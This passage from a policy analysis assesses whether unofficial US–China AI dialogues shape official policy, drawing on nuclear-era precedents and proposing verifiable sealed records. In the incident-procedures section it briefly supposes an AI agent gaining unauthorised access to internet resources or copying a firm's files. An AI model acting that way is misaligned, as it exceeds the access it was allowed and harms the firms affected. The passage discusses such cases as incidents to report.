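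If the participants are right that the Trump administration sends fewer officials to the meetings and asks for fewer briefings, it has had fewer chances to pick up proposals, and the 2026 results are less likely to have come from the dialogues. Comparing the two administrations also weakens the case that the dialogues influence policy. Trump's officials seem to have used Track II less than Biden's did, yet they have set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised a hotline, while Biden's held one bad meeting on AI and obtained one sentence on nuclear weapons.

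Two administrations are too few to prove anything. By 2026, AI systems were also much more capable, and Chinese participants had become keener to talk. Shanahan says he was hearing for the first time that AI was too important not to discuss, even from people who thought China was behind. If Chinese officials had changed their minds for the same reasons, they would have been more willing to hold talks whoever was president. Seven years of dialogues could have contributed to that shift, but their effect would be almost impossible to separate from that of the technology.

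Hass defends the Brookings–Tsinghua talks differently, saying that progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. This probably describes such groups accurately, but it also means that no disappointing year can count against them. Outsiders therefore need another way to tell a slow dialogue from an ineffective one, such as dated records of what participants told officials, released after a few years.

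### The November round

The September announcements left most of the incident channel undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Without an alert threshold, the channel might go unused because each government would wait for an obviously serious incident. The November round was supposed to settle such details.

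UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said preparations were continuing under the trade mechanism. Three days before that, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming. There appears to be no public confirmation that the meeting took place, or account of what it produced. The most recent official result on AI is therefore the Shenzhen understanding, which exists only in Bessent's description and some general Chinese wording.

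In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had put testing before release on the agenda two weeks earlier, in his speech to the National Committee, so an agreement on such requirements would not by itself show that an outside expert's proposal had succeeded. Abiri's proposal goes further, since he wants obligations where Bessent expected an exchange of methods. A later researcher should therefore check which of the two appears in the text of any agreement.

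## What the record suggests for AI risk dialogues

Organisers of AI dialogues can fairly ask for patience, because earlier dialogues also went years before anyone credited them with an official step. The table shows how long this took for three series. It includes a step if a participant or negotiator credits unofficial talks with it, even if the credit is doubtful.

| Series | First meeting | First official step that someone credits to it | Years (arithmetic) | Quality of the credit |
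|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | 1957 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 6 | Negotiators praised the conferences, but both governments had other reasons to sign |
| US–China nuclear series | 2004 | None by the last meeting in 2019 | 15, with no step | The main assessments agree that it failed to open official talks |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 2019 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | 5 | One American credits Track II talks in general and does not name this series |

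The two series with a credited step waited five and a half years on average. That figure is too low as a forecast, because it leaves out the nuclear series, which waited 15 years and got nothing. The usual correction counts every year of waiting:

average wait = total years waited / number of steps = (6 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 13 years

If an official step is equally likely in every year, a new dialogue has about a one in five chance of leading to one within three years. This estimate is weak because it rests on three well-known series and two doubtful claims that a dialogue led to a step. Including forgotten dialogues would probably lower it.

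Some dialogues have reached official policy much faster. The Oslo talks went from a first meeting to a signed declaration in under eight months, and ASEAN's leaders took up their research institutes' proposal within a year. In both cases governments already wanted a similar outcome. Washington and Beijing now have an official AI dialogue, so a proposal that is easy to carry out and fits its agenda could also reach official policy within months.

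AI companies work faster still. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe one example in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5. The old nuclear series met about once every eight months, so the whole episode could have fallen between two meetings.

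A proposal therefore has to stay useful until governments take it up, and it is fairly safe to infer that organisers should prefer proposals that age slowly. A Soviet scientist who accepted the case against missile defence in 1964 could still use it in 1972, because it did not depend on any particular missile. A rule about human control, or a procedure for reaching the right official at night, could last as long. A list of dangerous AI capabilities may be out of date by the next meeting. Legal definitions can age quickly too. For example, *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) took its definition of a dangerous type of model from an American executive order, which President Trump revoked eight months after the paper appeared.

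### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who plan AI dialogues often look to Pugwash. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) treat it as their most relevant precedent in *International AI safety dialogues*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that also published Guest and Williams's paper. They expect Chinese participants to have closer links to their government than the Americans have to theirs, as Soviet scientists did. The missile defence case suggests that such links help, which supports this part of the comparison.

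The comparison with earlier dialogues holds less well for the people who own the technology. Pugwash scientists discussed weapons that belonged to their governments, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI systems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* locates the expertise in small teams inside those companies. An official persuaded by a dialogue must still persuade or compel a company. Governments can do that, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 shows. Unofficial experts have less success. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

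Unlike nuclear physicists, company scientists can change practice at work without waiting for a minister. Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come this way. Their best example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists wrote safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted the guidelines. But by Guest and colleagues' count, only 12 of the 139 participants came from countries not allied with the US, and six of those 12 were Swiss. Asilomar shows that scientists can regulate their own field, but it gives little evidence about whether rivals can do so together.

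The AI dialogues may also have the wrong people for technical work. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, say that most participants in recent years were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They give no count, but Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the series with Brookings, so he knows at least one group first-hand. A former ambassador can help write an agenda or a crisis procedure but can't judge whether a test for dangerous behaviour works. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an exception, since most of their participants are scientists.

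Verification is another weak point. The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with the ABM Treaty by satellite, because missile defence sites and their radars are large and hard to hide. An AI model is a file that a company can copy or change in private. Guest and colleagues list a measure closer to counting missile sites, in which governments track who owns large clusters of the specialised chips that train advanced models. This would show who could train a powerful model, but testers would need access to the finished model to learn how it behaves. Chinese researchers have argued for access to the systems under discussion, and according to Asia Society, Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for sensitive technology.

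### Talking without giving secrets away

A Pugwash physicist could explain why missile defences were dangerous without describing how to build one. AI experts find it harder to discuss the dangers of their systems without sharing how to build them. Guest and Williams warn about "proliferation" (spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems) and "unintended capabilities disclosure" (revealing how advanced a country's systems already are). For example, training models on human feedback makes them easier to control but also more useful, so an expert who teaches a rival to do it well also helps the rival compete.

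Even a remark about safety can reveal capabilities. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's unreleased model could help to design a dangerous virus. The company would be 90 per cent likely to start testing for that danger if the model had the ability, and 30 per cent likely to test as a precaution if it did not. (These figures are invented.) If a participant mentions that the tests have started, the chance rises to

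(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43 per cent

The participant has broken no confidence about the model itself, and the listener's estimate has still more than doubled.

Some people want this information to leak, at least to their own side. Former American officials argued that the renewed official talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, South China Morning Post). Chinese officials can read the same article, which gives them a reason to send people who know very little.

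Guest and Williams recommend subjects that participants can discuss using only public information. Experts from companies can compare ways of assessing risk before release, as long as nobody reveals which dangers a particular company has begun to test for. They can discuss when researchers should delay publishing a result, but not how a company protects its models from theft. On technical safety, Guest and Williams suggest subjects that do little to make AI more powerful, such as preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. Trading programs caused an accident of this kind in the "flash crash" of 2010.

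These limits are sensible, but they reduce what a dialogue can offer officials, who can already read public information. From a dialogue that uses nothing else, officials can mainly learn how the other side interprets that information, which can still be valuable. Guest and Williams wrote in 2024 that China relied mostly on a single national AI regulator, while Asia Society describes authority spread over at least half a dozen Chinese bodies. An American official working from the 2024 description could spend months talking to the wrong agency, and a Chinese participant could correct the mistake without revealing a secret.

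The 2023 IAPS report also covers how to run the meetings:

- Let participants use what they hear but not say who said it, and consider naming only some of them in public.
- Take money from sources that neither side regards as partisan. Pugwash lost credibility in America because Cyrus Eaton, its early patron, seemed to favour communism.
- Invite people from other countries too, so that outsiders are less likely to see the meeting as part of the US–China contest.
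- Publish a summary, so that experts in each country know that experts in the other share their worries.
- Keep military uses of AI from dominating, because they encourage participants to think about winning.

Guest and colleagues drew this advice from past events, handbooks for conflict mediators and their own judgement, and say they had limited experience of such dialogues. One of the past events was a series of AI workshops, held since 2019 for participants from Eastern and Western countries, which did not focus on catastrophic risks. The advice on military subjects also fits poorly with the record. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, the one official step that a participant has publicly credited to the AI talks, concerned a military use of AI. The advice may still be right for its main audience, scientists worried about accidents, but diplomats and retired officers should probably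 ignore it.

### Who in government could use a proposal

Asia Society argues that Washington and Beijing both have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can test advanced models have little power over decisions made by people who can't. In Washington, the largest group of testers works at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the centre's agreements with companies are voluntary. The White House pushed out the centre's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but it has only a small staff working on AI and has not traditionally covered the subject.

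The gap is different in Beijing, where the foreign ministry relies on outside experts, including an institute at Tsinghua, the university that co-hosts the Brookings series. A Chinese participant should therefore find it fairly easy to get a proposal read by the ministry, which is step three of the five-step scale. But the ministry cannot give orders to the agencies responsible for industry, the internet or the armed forces, so the proposal could easily stop before step four. This inference is moderately strong. It matches what happened when nuclear experts recommended official talks and the Party declined, although in that case the leaders had heard the advice and did not want it.

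The paper also blames this gap for the end of the 2024 Geneva channel, which it says was run by generalist diplomats and White House staff. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American team, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, as technical experts who faced a Chinese delegation of political officials. The accounts may differ only in what they count as technical expertise, since both men held posts in technology policy, not model testing. Neither account shows that staffing ended the channel, and a change of president and a dispute over chips could have ended it regardless of who attended.

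If the gap is real, unofficial experts can offer something governments lack. Asia Society names several Chinese scientists as the most likely source of the working-level expertise that official talks will need, and says American officials have not engaged seriously with them so far. Some of these scientists signed the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

The Asia Society, which has a stake in this argument, runs a Track 1.5 dialogue with the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. The third meeting, in August 2026, drew about 40 people and covered AI among other subjects. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) lists Chinese officials among the attendees, but mentions only people from strategic and business circles on the American side. A Chinese professor told the newspaper that such meetings carry "feasible proposals" to decision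 makers, but gave no example. If no serving American officials came, the US government had to rely on private citizens' accounts of the discussion, while Chinese officials heard it directly.

### Limits on AI or help in a crisis

Experts disagree about what the official talks should aim for, so the organizers of a dialogue meant to help them have to choose. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology in the Biden administration, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ask too much. They want government specialists to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without any bargaining.

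They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In parallel action, each country adopts a safety measure because it considers the measure worthwhile, whatever the other does. They offer the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model because, in their view, the governments already held the same policy and negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Parallel action is enough when a measure pays for itself, but not when it costs a country its lead. Suppose that testing models for a month before release is worth 3 to a country when its own companies do it and another 3 when the rival's companies do it, and that a country that tests alone loses a lead worth 5 to its rival. (The numbers are invented.)

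| | The other country tests | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| **We test** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| **We do not** | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 |

Each country does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so parallel action gives both a payoff of 0 when each could have had 6. An agreement could get them to 6, but each would be tempted to cheat for 8 and would therefore want to verify the other's tests. McGuire's aim addresses this problem, which the modest approach does not address, but immature verification is the main obstacle to achieving that aim.

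The record supports modest aims for now. The ABM Treaty came 15 years after the first Pugwash meeting and needed official negotiators, while China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking required a threat of sanctions and lasted two or three years. Washington can also limit Chinese AI without Beijing's consent. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to Reuters, four days before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on television what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen. McGuire himself said that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

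Crisis procedures have better precedents, though they can disappear in a crisis, as the military channels with China did in 2022. Triolo thinks the AI incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Plausible and implausible results

| Possible result | Closest precedent | Expectation | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
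| Shared terms | The nuclear series, after four or five years | Likely | Fairly strong, because experts can do it without a government decision |
| Agenda items for official talks | Southeast Asian experts' definition of preventive diplomacy | Likely, but hard to prove | Moderate, because officials often think of the same items |
| Incident procedures | India and Pakistan's notices of missile tests | Plausible while officials are still designing the channel | Moderate, because the precedents had other causes too |
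| Limits on training or releasing models | The ABM Treaty | Unlikely in the next few years | Fairly strong |
| Inspection of companies' models by the rival government | None from a dialogue; official negotiators let Soviet inspectors monitor a missile plant in Utah from 1988 | Very unlikely | Fairly strong, though one crisis could change it |

Agreeing on shared terms is the easiest place to start. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts write a glossary explaining how AI safety terms differ in English and Chinese, and note that a nuclear glossary seems to have helped earlier cooperation. The two governments' announcements do not even use the same name for the technology.

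Agenda items will be the hardest results to attribute to Track II dialogues. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange methods of testing models before release, Sputnik reported, and the IAPS report had recommended that subject for dialogues three years earlier. But the recommendation came from a survey in which 98 per cent of 51 experts said that companies should assess risks before release, and officials could have got the idea directly from that survey.

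Dialogues could make a more distinctive contribution to incident procedures, because experts still disagree about when one government should alert the other. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An American agent that copied files from a Chinese firm but damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A dialogue could take ten real incidents, ask each side separately which ones warranted an alert, and give both governments the list of disagreements. This would cost little and require no secrets, though Triolo points out that both governments must first make their own companies report incidents.

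### Records that would let others check

Outsiders cannot check the claim that quiet dialogue made the 2024 nuclear statement possible, because no dated record is public. With little effort, organisers could make future claims easier to check. After each meeting, someone from each side could write a page stating what the group proposed, who would take it to which office, and by when. They could then add the official's reply and seal the record for five or ten years.

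Readers may suspect that someone wrote a sealed record after the fact. Organisers can prevent this by publishing a "hash" of each record on the day they write it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one letter produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. When the organisers open the record, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. An organiser could still seal 50 predictions and open only the one that came true, so organisers also need to number the records consecutively and promise to open them all.

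A dated memo shows that a proposal reached an official, but not that it made a difference. To measure its effect, organisers could ask experts who do not attend the dialogue to estimate, before each meeting, how likely the two governments are to adopt various measures within two years. If these experts already gave a pledge on nuclear weapons an 80 per cent chance, organisers could credit the dialogue with at most the other 20 points. Estimates for such a pledge would probably have been high in 2023, given the press reports before the Woodside summit.

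Organisers with several good proposals could go further and draw lots to decide which to take to officials first, holding the others back for six months. Suppose 12 dialogues did this with four proposals each, and within the six months officials raised eight of the 24 early proposals and two of the 24 delayed ones. That would suggest that briefing officials increased a proposal's chance of being raised by 25 percentage points. Many organisers will not want to delay a good proposal, particularly an urgent one, but most can't brief officials on everything at once anyway.

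The Chinese half of the record would be much harder to obtain. If a Chinese participant wrote down which official liked a foreign proposal, a leak could harm both the participant and the official. A university in Singapore or Switzerland could hold the sealed records, and the Chinese pages could name offices instead of people. If even that is too dangerous, an American record alone would still show which proposals came from the Chinese side and when Washington first heard of them.
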